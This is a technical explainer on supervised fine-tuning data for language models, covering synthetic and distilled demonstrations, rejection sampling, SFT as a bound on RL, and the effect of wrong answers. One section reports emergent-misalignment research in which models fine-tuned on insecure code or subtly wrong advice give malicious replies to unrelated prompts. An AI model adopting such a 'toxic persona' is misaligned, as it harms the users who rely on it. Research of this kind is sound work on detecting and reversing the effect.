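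Fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations were enough to improve reasoning substantially in 2025 work by Muennighoff and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues. Both teams favoured hard and varied problems. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and describes an extreme case in which ten demonstrations improved reasoning even though their content was corrupted. They can hardly have taught the model any mathematics, so they probably drew out an ability it already had. The survey also reports that weak models may struggle to learn from long chains of thought, so a small set saves money only if someone has already paid for a strong base model.

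### Prompts and answers from a few seeds

A base model can generate the examples itself. For *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and GPT-3 generated the rest.

In each round, a program showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the human-written tasks and two that the model had produced earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list. Its tendency to reply to an instruction with more instructions made it a poor assistant but was useful here. GPT-3 then identified which new tasks were classification tasks and wrote examples for every task. For most tasks, it wrote an input first and then the answer. This order worked badly for classification. When asked to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences, so nearly all the examples had the same label. For classification tasks,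 it therefore chose the label first and then wrote an input to match.

Finally, software removed poor or repetitive material. It removed any new instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to an earlier one was 0.7 or more. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The software also removed duplicate examples, examples that gave different answers to the same input, and instructions that mentioned things GPT-3 could not process, such as images.

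This produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 per seed, and 82,439 examples. The same number of human-written examples would have cost roughly $41,000 to $82,000 at the $0.50 to $1.00 quoted earlier for a simple one. SFT on this data raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. The starting score was very low partly because GPT-3 did not stop writing when its answer was complete. On 252 new tasks closer to what users want, the fine-tuned model's share of acceptable answers was 5 percentage points below that of the same InstructGPT model.

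Many of the examples were wrong, however. One of the researchers checked 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were correct. Wang, Kordi and colleagues argue that the data was still useful because most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly correct. To measure the effect of the errors, they had a stronger InstructGPT model rewrite the answers to the same prompts, and the results improved by 10%.

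Repetition is harder to measure. The filter compares words rather than meanings, so it would keep both "Give three reasons to exercise" and "Why should people work out?" Performance on the 252 tasks almost stopped improving after about 16,000 instructions, possibly because later instructions added little new, although the noisy answers may also have contributed. The researchers warn that the method probably helps most with tasks that are common in the model's original training text, and that it can amplify social biases.

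Stanford's Alpaca followed in 2023. According to *REFINE-AF* (2025), its creators used the Self-Instruct pipeline with a more detailed prompt to produce 52,000 examples. A stronger OpenAI model that could already follow instructions generated the text, so Alpaca is also an example of copying another company's model.

### Copying a stronger model

Copying a model is cheap. At the $0.0023 per demonstration that Raghavendra and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, a set the size of Alpaca would cost about $120. Some early projects reported that their copies were nearly as good as the originals. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested these claims by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT.

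The researchers built two kinds of dataset. The broad one combined ChatGPT's answers from a research dataset and public chat channels with roughly 50,000 conversations that users had shared online. It cost nothing to collect. The narrow one was for imitating ChatGPT on a single task, answering short factual questions like those in a test called Natural Questions. To build it, they gave ChatGPT examples from a set of ten questions and answers and had it generate 6,000 more.

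At first the broad models looked impressive. About 70 crowd workers compared their responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and they rated around 70% of the best model's responses as equal or better. The scores on Natural Questions were much less flattering:

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow factual questions | 22 | 27 |

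ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad data lowered both models' scores, while training on the narrow data closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. The broad data also didn't improve scores on a general knowledge test or a programming test, even when the researchers added more of it. Larger base models did better on all these tests.

The broad models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time with the most imitation data, close to the 83% rate at which a second sample from ChatGPT matched the first. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model's explanation of a technical concept had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss such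 errors, and GPT-4 showed similar preferences as a judge.

The Natural Questions scores may have fallen without the models losing knowledge, because the test requires an exact match with a short answer and training on conversations encourages longer replies. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such losses to a tension between conversational data and the benchmarks. But a change of format alone would not explain why the narrow data was so much better than the broad data at raising scores above the starting point, unless the base models had known many more answers than they gave. The study provides good support for its more modest conclusion that a broad sample of ChatGPT's conversations did not give these base models ChatGPT's knowledge, and that copying a specific skill was much more practical.

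### What reasoning traces changed

A model can learn to copy both a stronger model's finished answers and its written reasoning. Researchers were already training smaller models on written reasoning in 2022. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used solutions written out by its reasoning model R1 for SFT on smaller Qwen and Llama models in 2025. The loss was the same as in the 2023 imitation study, but the demonstrations now included the intermediate steps. A student model can learn to break a problem down or check a result only if the demonstrations contain examples of it. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues report that models trained only on the shortest correct solutions did not learn to backtrack from mistakes.

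Researchers disagree about how much of this gain is new ability. The ten corrupted demonstrations suggest that part of it comes from copying a format, as in 2023. But Yu and colleagues cite studies in which SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts. If training had only made the model use its existing abilities more reliably, that number should have changed little. They also cite evidence that models trained on chains of thought can combine simple skills to solve more complex problems.

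These results fit the 2023 study better than they first appear to. Gudibande and colleagues had found that specific skills, such as mathematics and programming, are much easier to copy than general knowledge. They had also predicted that better base models would help more than additional imitation data. A capable teacher is still necessary, but the strongest one available is not always the best. Yu and colleagues report that teachers whose solutions go directly to the answer can be more effective than teachers that explore many branches.

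### Where current training data comes from

*Motif 3* (2026), a technical report from Motif Technologies, describes combining these sources to fine-tune a model with 314 billion parameters. The SFT data came mainly from Nemotron, a family of datasets that NVIDIA publishes. Motif Technologies added other collected and synthetic data to cover instructions, reasoning, programming, knowledge and the use of software tools.

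Motif Technologies also generated examples to correct its model's weaknesses. It trained a preliminary SFT model, had the model attempt multi-step tasks, and identified the decisions that tended to go wrong in failed attempts. It then generated similar situations and obtained corrected actions for them. The final model was trained on the combined data, starting from the base model rather than the preliminary one.

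The base model was also trained on a lot of relevant material before SFT. About 70% of its original training text came from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections, one of which contains instruction-like data, and the mixture included a small proportion of written reasoning. This earlier training may therefore provide some of what developers once bought as demonstrations. Motif Technologies can reuse the Nemotron data cheaply because NVIDIA has already produced it.

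Other developers rely on teachers as well. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* quotes a report in which Google says the later training of its Gemma 3 models relies on distillation from a large instruction-trained model. It also finds that many developers now train specialist versions of their own model, for instance one for mathematics and one for code, and use them to teach a single general model. These teachers are usually the same size as the student and better only in their own field. With this method, a developer doesn't need access to a bigger model but has to pay to train each specialist.

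### Keeping the model's own correct answers

A model can also supply its own demonstrations if there is a way to check them. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and SFT uses only those that pass the check. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) used this idea to teach reasoning. It started with a few written-out solutions and a large set of problems that had none, then repeatedly trained the model on the reasoning it had produced that led to right answers.

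Motif Technologies used this kind of filtering for software engineering. It built tasks from code changes in public repositories and kept only the model-written attempts that passed the corresponding tests. It also removed attempts in which the model had found the official solution in a repository or elsewhere, since these would pass without showing how to solve the problem.

How many demonstrations this produces depends on how often the model succeeds. If each answer passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one passing answer from $k$ attempts is

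$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 20% pass rate and eight attempts, this is $1-0.8^8$, or about 83%. The yield falls quickly for harder prompts:

| Pass rate | Prompts with at least one kept answer, out of eight attempts | Attempts needed per kept answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 2 |
| 20% | 83% | 5 |
| 5% | 34% | 20 |
| 1% | 8% | 100 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

The yield can be much lower when a 20% pass rate is an average over prompts of uneven difficulty. If the model solves half the prompts 40% of the time and never solves the other half, only about 49% of all prompts get a kept answer. The data also over-represents prompts the model can already solve reliably, because a prompt with a 50% pass rate produces fifty times as many correct answers as one with a 1% pass rate. Trainers can limit this imbalance by capping the number of answers they keep for each prompt.

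Sampling more responses doesn't help with prompts that the model never solves. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that RL has the same difficulty, because a model that learns only from its own attempts gets almost no positive signal when its success rate approaches zero, while a demonstration provides one immediately. Motif Technologies removed such prompts before RL, after four to eight failed attempts. Yu and colleagues describe another option, in which the developer shows the model a reference answer and has it write a solution that leads there. This requires a reference answer, which may be much cheaper to obtain than a full solution.

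Errors in the checker matter most on hard prompts. Suppose it passes every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of the model's answers are correct, about 17% of the kept answers are wrong. If only 1% are correct, about 83% of the kept answers are wrong, because wrong answers far outnumber correct ones before filtering. In mathematics, a checker that tests only the final result can pass faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Yu and colleagues cite work showing that filtering by the relevance and coherence of individual steps gives better results than filtering by the final answer alone.

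### Filtered fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Training on the answers that pass resembles a simpler form of RL. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on an RL objective, which is a quantity the objective cannot fall below. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the proof step by step.

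Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. The RL objective is the model's pass rate:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]$$

The answers in the dataset came from some source $\mu$, which may be an earlier copy of the model. If $\mu$ could have produced any answer that $\pi$ might give, the pass rate of $\pi$ can be calculated from $\mu$'s answers by giving more weight to those that $\pi$ is more likely to write:

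$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1+\log u$, with equality only at $u=1$. Using the ratio of the two probabilities as $u$ gives

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[R(x,y)\left(1+\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\mu(y\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Answers that fail contribute nothing because $R$ is 0. Among the remaining terms, only $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ changes during training, so maximising the right-hand side is the same as minimising the SFT loss on the answers that passed.

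The bound equals the true pass rate when the model being trained is still identical to the source. The two also have the same gradient at that point, so the first small step of SFT on a model's own correct answers goes in the same direction as a basic RL step with a pass-or-fail reward. After that, the bound is lower than the pass rate. Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, to which the source gave a probability of 0.2. If training raises this to 0.4, the true pass rate is 0.4 and the bound is 0.34. If training raises it to 0.8, the bound is only 0.48. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also notes that the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the source.

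Qin and Springenberg's remedy is to weight each kept answer by how likely the current model is to write it, compared with the source. This gives a tighter bound, and their version scored 66.7% on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. A simpler remedy is to sample again. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training without the failed answers encourages the model to stay close to its data source, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples. Each new round takes more computation and checking.

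The mathematics also applies to demonstrations written by people, if we treat them as the passing answers from an unknown human source. But a person's answers may differ greatly from the model's, and then the bound can be loose from the start. How much the pass rate in the formula tells us also depends on the quality of the check used to measure it.

### When no reliable checker exists

For tasks that no program can test, such as writing a eulogy or a business plan, developers can train a model to check the answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) argues that this works best when judging an answer is simpler than producing one, because the checker is then relatively easy to learn from preference data.

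*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tried a version of rejection sampling in which the model wrote several answers to each instruction and SFT used the one that a learned reward model scored highest. The RL algorithm PPO worked better, raising the model's win rate against DaVinci003 from 44% to 55%. The researchers also used OpenAI's models in place of human judges, at about $6 per 1,000 judgments, roughly a fiftieth of what people cost. But GPT-4 with a basic prompt agreed with human judges only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

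Sampling more answers can average out a judge's random mistakes, but not a consistent preference for the wrong thing. Two examples of such a preference are GPT-4o's preference for LIMA-style answers to mathematics problems and the crowd workers' approval of confident imitations of ChatGPT. A filter with that bias would select well-presented errors, and SFT would then make the model more likely to produce them.

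Reducing the bias takes more information about what a good answer looks like. To train its specialist in spreadsheets, slides and written reports, Motif Technologies had a model compare each document with a reference, using criteria for that task. The model made each comparison twice, with the order swapped, so that position would not decide the result. Producing references and criteria of this quality takes expert work. The cheaper methods spend less on writing answers and more on prompts, teachers and checkers, and they save the least in fields where only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one.

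## Why the training loss cannot treat a wrong answer as wrong

The SFT loss has no term for whether a demonstration is good, so it trains the model to imitate every response in the data. Developers therefore filter out wrong answers, because their only other option is to let the model imitate them.

### The capital of Australia

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and every possible answer is a single token. Before training, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "Sydney" 0.4 and all other answers together 0.1. As before, the push on each token's logit is the token's target (1 or 0) minus its probability.

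| Answer | Probability before | Push, training on "Canberra" | Probability after | Push, training on "Sydney" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.70 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| Sydney | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.23 | +0.6 | 0.65 |
| All others | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.08 | −0.1 | 0.08 |

The new probabilities assume that the logits move by exactly these amounts and that the other answers behave like a single token.

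Training on "Canberra" lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.4 to 0.23 because the two tokens compete for probability, not because "Sydney" is wrong. If the model had instead given 0.4 to "The", the first word of "The capital is Canberra", that token would get the same push of −0.4 and fall to the same 0.23, although it begins a correct answer. And if a careless demonstrator writes "Sydney", the same rule raises its probability to 0.65.

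Correct demonstrations don't cancel wrong ones, even when they outnumber them. If 95 of every 100 demonstrations answer "Canberra" and five answer "Sydney", the loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. At that point, each correct demonstration pushes the "Sydney" logit down by 0.05 and each wrong one pushes it up by 0.95, so the pushes sum to zero over the 100 demonstrations. A program that always picks the most likely token would still answer correctly, but one that samples would answer "Sydney" about one time in twenty.

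*RLHF Deciphered* sets the update for SFT beside the update for a basic form of RL:

$$\text{SFT: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

In RL the reward $R$ multiplies the update. If the model answers "Sydney" and the reward is −1, all the pushes from training on "Sydney" change sign. "Sydney" gets −0.6, "Canberra" gets +0.5 and the other answers share +0.1. A correct paraphrase would now rise along with "Canberra". The reward must be negative for this to happen, because with a reward of 0 the wrong answer would have no effect, as if a filter had removed it. SFT in effect gives every demonstration a reward of +1.

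### What the loss leaves out

The loss does not reflect how much a mistake matters. Suppose a demonstration tells an adult to take 500 mg of paracetamol, and the model gives "500" a probability of 0.5. The loss at that position is 0.69 whether the remaining probability is on "two", as in "two 250 mg tablets", or on "5000", a dangerous overdose. If the demonstration opens with "Certainly", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.1, the opening adds 2.30 to the loss, more than three times as much as the dose. *RLHF Deciphered* criticizes base-model training for weighting important and unimportant errors equally, and SFT uses the same loss.

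The loss also does not penalize the model for confidently making things up. The model does not generate answers during SFT, so if it would answer a legal question by citing a court case that never existed, the loss is not computed on that citation. A demonstration that cites a real case makes that citation more likely, and the invented one becomes less likely only because the two compete for probability. If the demonstrator made up the case, SFT makes the invented citation more likely. A developer can add demonstrations that admit uncertainty, but the model learns to imitate these too, and the loss does not check whether the model is actually uncertain.

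A failed answer may also be mostly right. Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps and gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. About 40% of its solutions will contain a mistake, but those faulty solutions will have only 1.25 wrong steps on average. Discarding a faulty solution therefore loses an average of 8.75 right steps. Training on it makes the wrong steps more likely along with the right ones, because the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

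### How much damage errors do

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, measured the effect of increasing the share of bad solutions in the training data. They had Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT write deliberately flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a manual check found invented formulas and false lemmas in them. They mixed the flawed solutions with solutions by the same model that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

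| Training data | Best accuracy on 500 test problems | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, right final answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% flawed | 8% | 0.59 |
| Human-written, correct | 17% | 0.86 |

The base model solved 12% of the test problems without any examples in its prompt, so training on wholly flawed solutions made it worse. Yet the loss was almost the same for all the model-written sets, and it was lower on the flawed solutions than on the correct human ones, which were less like the model's own writing. The accuracies come from the best checkpoint of each run, which probably overstates all of them, but they still decline steadily.

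Models can also copy good and bad parts of the same demonstration. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained models on incorrect reasoning steps paired with correct final answers. Their final answers were at least as accurate as those of models trained on correct steps, but their intermediate steps were less accurate. The paper hypothesizes that SFT encourages a model to reproduce the wrong steps and the right answer together.

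### From insecure code to malicious advice

Bad demonstrations can affect behaviour on subjects they never mention. This is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models that already worked as assistants, including GPT-4o, on code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic responses to general prompts. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code framed as educational. The second control suggests that the effect depends on what the context implies about the answer as well as on the flaws in the code.

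Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers and tested the resulting models on 44 prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

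Fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers produced misalignment, while fine-tuning on the matching correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain that difference, since the researchers treated absurd or satirical responses as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more of them.

The rate of misaligned responses varies with the model and the test. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned responses 40% of the time while remaining coherent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after training on medical data, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports, based on 1,344 responses from each model to prompts outside its training subject. Even strongly affected models usually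 behave normally, so a short test could miss the problem.

The loss of earlier safety training can't fully explain why SFT on wrong answers makes a model broadly misaligned, although the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect in those terms. OpenAI's researchers tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before SFT on wrong answers, it had a misalignment score of 7%, and its harmful responses came from a few narrow areas. Afterward, it was broadly misaligned, to a degree similar to the ordinary version.

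Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

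This suggests how the loss could produce the effect. A base model learns to continue text by many kinds of speakers, including malicious ones. Strengthening a feature that represents malicious speakers makes bad car advice more likely, which lowers the loss on training examples that contain it. The same feature also affects answers about money or politics, but the training data does not cover those subjects, so the loss does not penalize the change.

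Later work supports part of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public weights and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening individual features. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial prompts and responses based on the same content did. This suggests that demonstrations of an assistant acting like a villain are more dangerous as training data than stories about villains.

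The OpenAI team also produced this effect with RL, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. RL protects against the effect only if the grader scores answers correctly.

Ordinary mistakes in a demonstration set are probably less harmful than these experiments might suggest. Most of the training sets contained only deliberately bad answers written by a model. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared with 25% bad answers for health advice and with 75% for code. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was ordinary chat, and only one of six models trained on bad advice became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18% (±8 points). About four in ten answers in the Self-Instruct data were wrong, but training on the data still made GPT-3 more useful. The Self-Instruct tests did not measure malice, however.

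However, a low score does not prove that a small share of bad answers is harmless. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the data was bad, before any misalignment appeared on the 44 prompts. In this case, SFT easily reversed the damage by giving the model better answers to imitate. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

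### Solutions with wrong final answers

Several experiments seem to contradict all this, because models improved after training on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. The most striking results come from *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had the model Qwen3-8B write solutions to mathematics problems and to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Software labelled each solution positive if its final answer matched a reference answer and negative if it did not. The researchers then fine-tuned five other models on either positive or negative solutions, using equal numbers in each case.

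Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% on four mathematics tests whether it was trained on the positive or the negative mathematics solutions. But on MMLU, which was outside its training subject, its score rose from 55.8% before training to 61.0% with the positive solutions and 73.1% with the negative ones. The other models showed similar gaps outside mathematics.

The researchers attribute this to the variety of mistakes in the negative solutions, which they argue slows overfitting and encourages a model to explore more lines of reasoning. Models trained on negative solutions did use words such as "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often, and they spread their probability over more possible next tokens.

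The makeup of the negative set makes this explanation doubtful. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign an error type to every negative solution, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics solutions in a category called "Evaluation System". According to the prompt in the paper's appendix, this category covers wrong reference answers ("Incorrect Ground Truth") and correct answers that the software misread ("Correct Answer Parsing Error"). If Gemini classified the solutions correctly, 71% of the mathematics solutions in the negative set had no mistake that would explain why they were marked wrong. Even if Gemini was wrong about a third of these, nearly half of the mathematics solutions in the set would still be correct.

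Some of the others were wrong in only one place. In an example from the appendix, the task is to find a car's average speed from a graph of the distance it has travelled. The model misread the scale, taking each grid line as 40 miles instead of 20, and answered 64 miles per hour instead of 32. The rest of its reasoning was sound. A student model that imitates this solution gets useful practice at calculating a speed, but it also imitates the misreading of the graph.

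The MMLU training set is a better test, because Gemini put only 2,024 of the set's 8,697 negative solutions (23%) in the "Evaluation System" category and nearly half under logical errors. The table shows how many more percentage points a model gained outside the training subject from the negative solutions than from the positive ones.

| Model | Trained on mathematics, tested on general reasoning | Trained on MMLU, tested on mathematics |
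|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +10.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +10.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3 | +4.3 |

With more real errors in the data, the advantage was much smaller, and it disappeared in the two largest models. If varied mistakes were the cause, the benefit should have been at least as large with the MMLU set. Excluding one test with only 40 problems also cuts the gain for Qwen2.5-7B from 3.6 points to about 1.5. Within the training subject, all four Qwen models did better with the positive solutions, by 2.3 to 5.0 points.

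It is unclear why the negative mathematics solutions helped so much. The two sets may differ in the kinds of problems they cover or the form of their answers. Answers that software misreads are likely to have an unusual format, and practice with unusual formats could help on a multiple-choice test. Format clearly affected some scores. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66% on MMLU but less than 1% on a harder version, MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. The model must often have failed to give an answer that the software could read. A model trained on positive and negative solutions together did almost as well outside mathematics as one trained on the negative solutions alone, which also suggests that the positive set was missing something useful.

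Selecting examples by final answer can change a dataset in other ways too. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), keeping only correct solutions removed many long attempts at difficult problems. Training on the unfiltered set worked better, but that set also had 1,000 examples against 421. Yu and colleagues warn that many findings about what makes good reasoning data are correlational, because properties such as length and difficulty tend to change together.

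Other comparisons give mixed results:

- *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-14B scored 53.5% after training on a weaker model's correct solutions, 50.3% with only incorrect ones and 50.0% with both.
- *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions and tested it for social bias. Correct reasoning gave the best results, and the full set did better than incorrect reasoning alone.
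- Chandra and colleagues found that solutions with wrong answers worked slightly better than solutions with right answers on school mathematics, with accuracies of 40% and 38% for Gemma-2-2B. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, right answers were far better, at 36% against 16%.

A single wrong operation is enough to make a Countdown answer wrong, so the Countdown result makes sense if wrong solutions help because of their correct parts. Chandra and colleagues also read ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers, all by Gemma-2-27B-IT. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One of those four counted the same choices twice and reached the correct total by luck. The final answer therefore does not reliably show how much of a solution's reasoning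 is good.

In all of these experiments, the labels determined which solutions went into each training set, but the loss did not use the labels. Relabelling the negative solutions in those sets as positive would not have changed the training. A model can benefit from negative solutions because they contain good steps, a useful format or a habit of checking, but it gets no information that their final answers are wrong.

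### Wrong answers before reinforcement learning

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL on eight kinds of puzzle and collected solutions from the resulting models. They separated the correct solutions from the incorrect ones, ran SFT on a fresh copy of the original model with each group, and then trained each copy with RL. Sudoku had no correct group because the model never solved a Sudoku puzzle.

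Incorrect solutions prepared the model for RL about as well as correct ones on every puzzle the researchers could compare, except one about statements that refer to each other. With a larger model on Countdown, the two versions finished at 37.5% and 40.5%. The researchers suggest that the format of the solutions is enough to give RL a starting point. The information about which answers were wrong came from the RL reward, which was up to 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format.

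Format alone was not enough, however. In another test, the researchers shuffled the data so that each question came with the solution to a different one. RL then made almost no progress on Countdown or on Arc 1D, a puzzle about finding the rule that transforms a row of numbers, even though the solutions were still well formed. Shuffled solutions teach the model to ignore the question in the prompt, while incorrect ones at least give it an example of working on that question.

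The researchers also wrote programs to generate demonstrations that contain a wrong turn, a statement that it has failed, a return to an earlier step and then the right answer. After SFT and RL, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 69.7% of Countdown puzzles when each demonstration had included one such detour, compared with 38.9% when there were none. On Sudoku, five detours raised its score from 14.4% to 28.9%. SFT can therefore teach a model to reject a bad step if the demonstrations include examples of this.

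But the bad step is part of the demonstration, so SFT also makes the model more likely to take it. This may be why accuracy on Arc 1D, the easiest of the three puzzles, fell from 90.1% with no detours to 86.9% with one and 84.8% with three.

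## Methods that make wrong answers usable

A developer can help a model learn from a mistake without teaching it to make that mistake by leaving the mistake in the demonstration but excluding it from the loss. Several methods, including this one, keep the SFT loss and change only the data or how the data is weighted. Other methods add a loss term that lowers the probability of bad answers, or use the model's own answers as the bad examples.

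### Masking the mistake

The mask that removes the prompt from the loss can also cover part of the response. Suppose a demonstration reads "Sydney. No, that is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra." If the mask is 0 for "Sydney" and 1 for the rest, the model learns to correct the mistake, but the loss does not make the mistake more likely.

*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to competition mathematics. The researchers had found that reasoning models spend much of their output checking and revising, but that over 90% of the revisions left a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong. To teach more useful revision, they collected right and wrong solutions from several models and had teacher models write a critique of each one. For a wrong solution, the teacher also wrote a revision, and the researchers kept the example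 only if the final answer was correct. The mask was 0 for the tokens of a wrong first solution and 1 for the tokens of the critique and revision. If the first solution was right, the example ended after the critique, so the model also learned when to stop.

Removing the mask lowered scores on all the benchmarks in the comparison. But masked training was only the start of a longer process, and on its own it made two of the three models worse. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

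| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released assistant | 43.6 | 34.1 | 24.7 |
| Masked SFT | 39.2 | 26.5 | 29.2 |
| Masked SFT, then two stages of RL | 48.0 | 39.8 | 34.3 |
| RL only | 46.6 | 39.0 | 31.6 |

Masked SFT improved the models' judgments of their own answers. For the 7B model, the share of correct judgments on mathematics rose from 56% to 72%, and the first stage of RL raised it to 87%. The models learned much more from the demonstrations about recognizing wrong answers than about finding right ones. The whole procedure beat RL alone by 0.7 to 2.6 points, a modest gain given the extra critiques and revisions.

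### Corrections and critiques

A teacher can also replace a failed step with a better one. Motif Technologies used its preliminary model's failures on multi-step tasks this way. Each corrected action came with the interaction history up to that point, so the final model could learn what to do after a particular series of commands and results. The final scores also reflect other training data, seven specialist teachers, and a distillation stage, so they can't show how much the corrections contributed.

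The method depends on finding the step that caused the failure. If a software agent edits the wrong file at step 5 and a test fails at step 30, training on a corrected action at step 30 teaches the agent to handle the failed test but not to choose the right file.

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) drops the corrected answer and trains on the critique alone. The prompt contains a question and a possibly faulty answer, and the model learns to imitate GPT-4o's critique of that answer. Because the answer is part of the prompt, the usual mask excludes it from the loss. Models trained this way scored 4–10% higher than models trained with ordinary SFT across six mathematics benchmarks. They also matched SimpleRL, a replication of DeepSeek's R1 that used 140 times as much computation.

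The comparison with SimpleRL is less favourable than it looks, because RL with a checker does not need a stronger model to explain what is wrong with thousands of answers. A good critique often includes the correct reasoning, so the student learns some mathematics from the teacher as well as how to judge an answer. But if GPT-4o objects to a valid step, the student learns to make the same objection.

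### Tags and weights

Tagging needs only a label for each answer. The developer adds a word such as "correct" or "incorrect" to each training prompt, then adds "correct" to every prompt when people use the model. In the earlier example, where five of 100 demonstrations gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the loss was lowest when the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.05. With accurate tags, the loss is lowest when that probability is 0 after "correct" and 1 after "incorrect".

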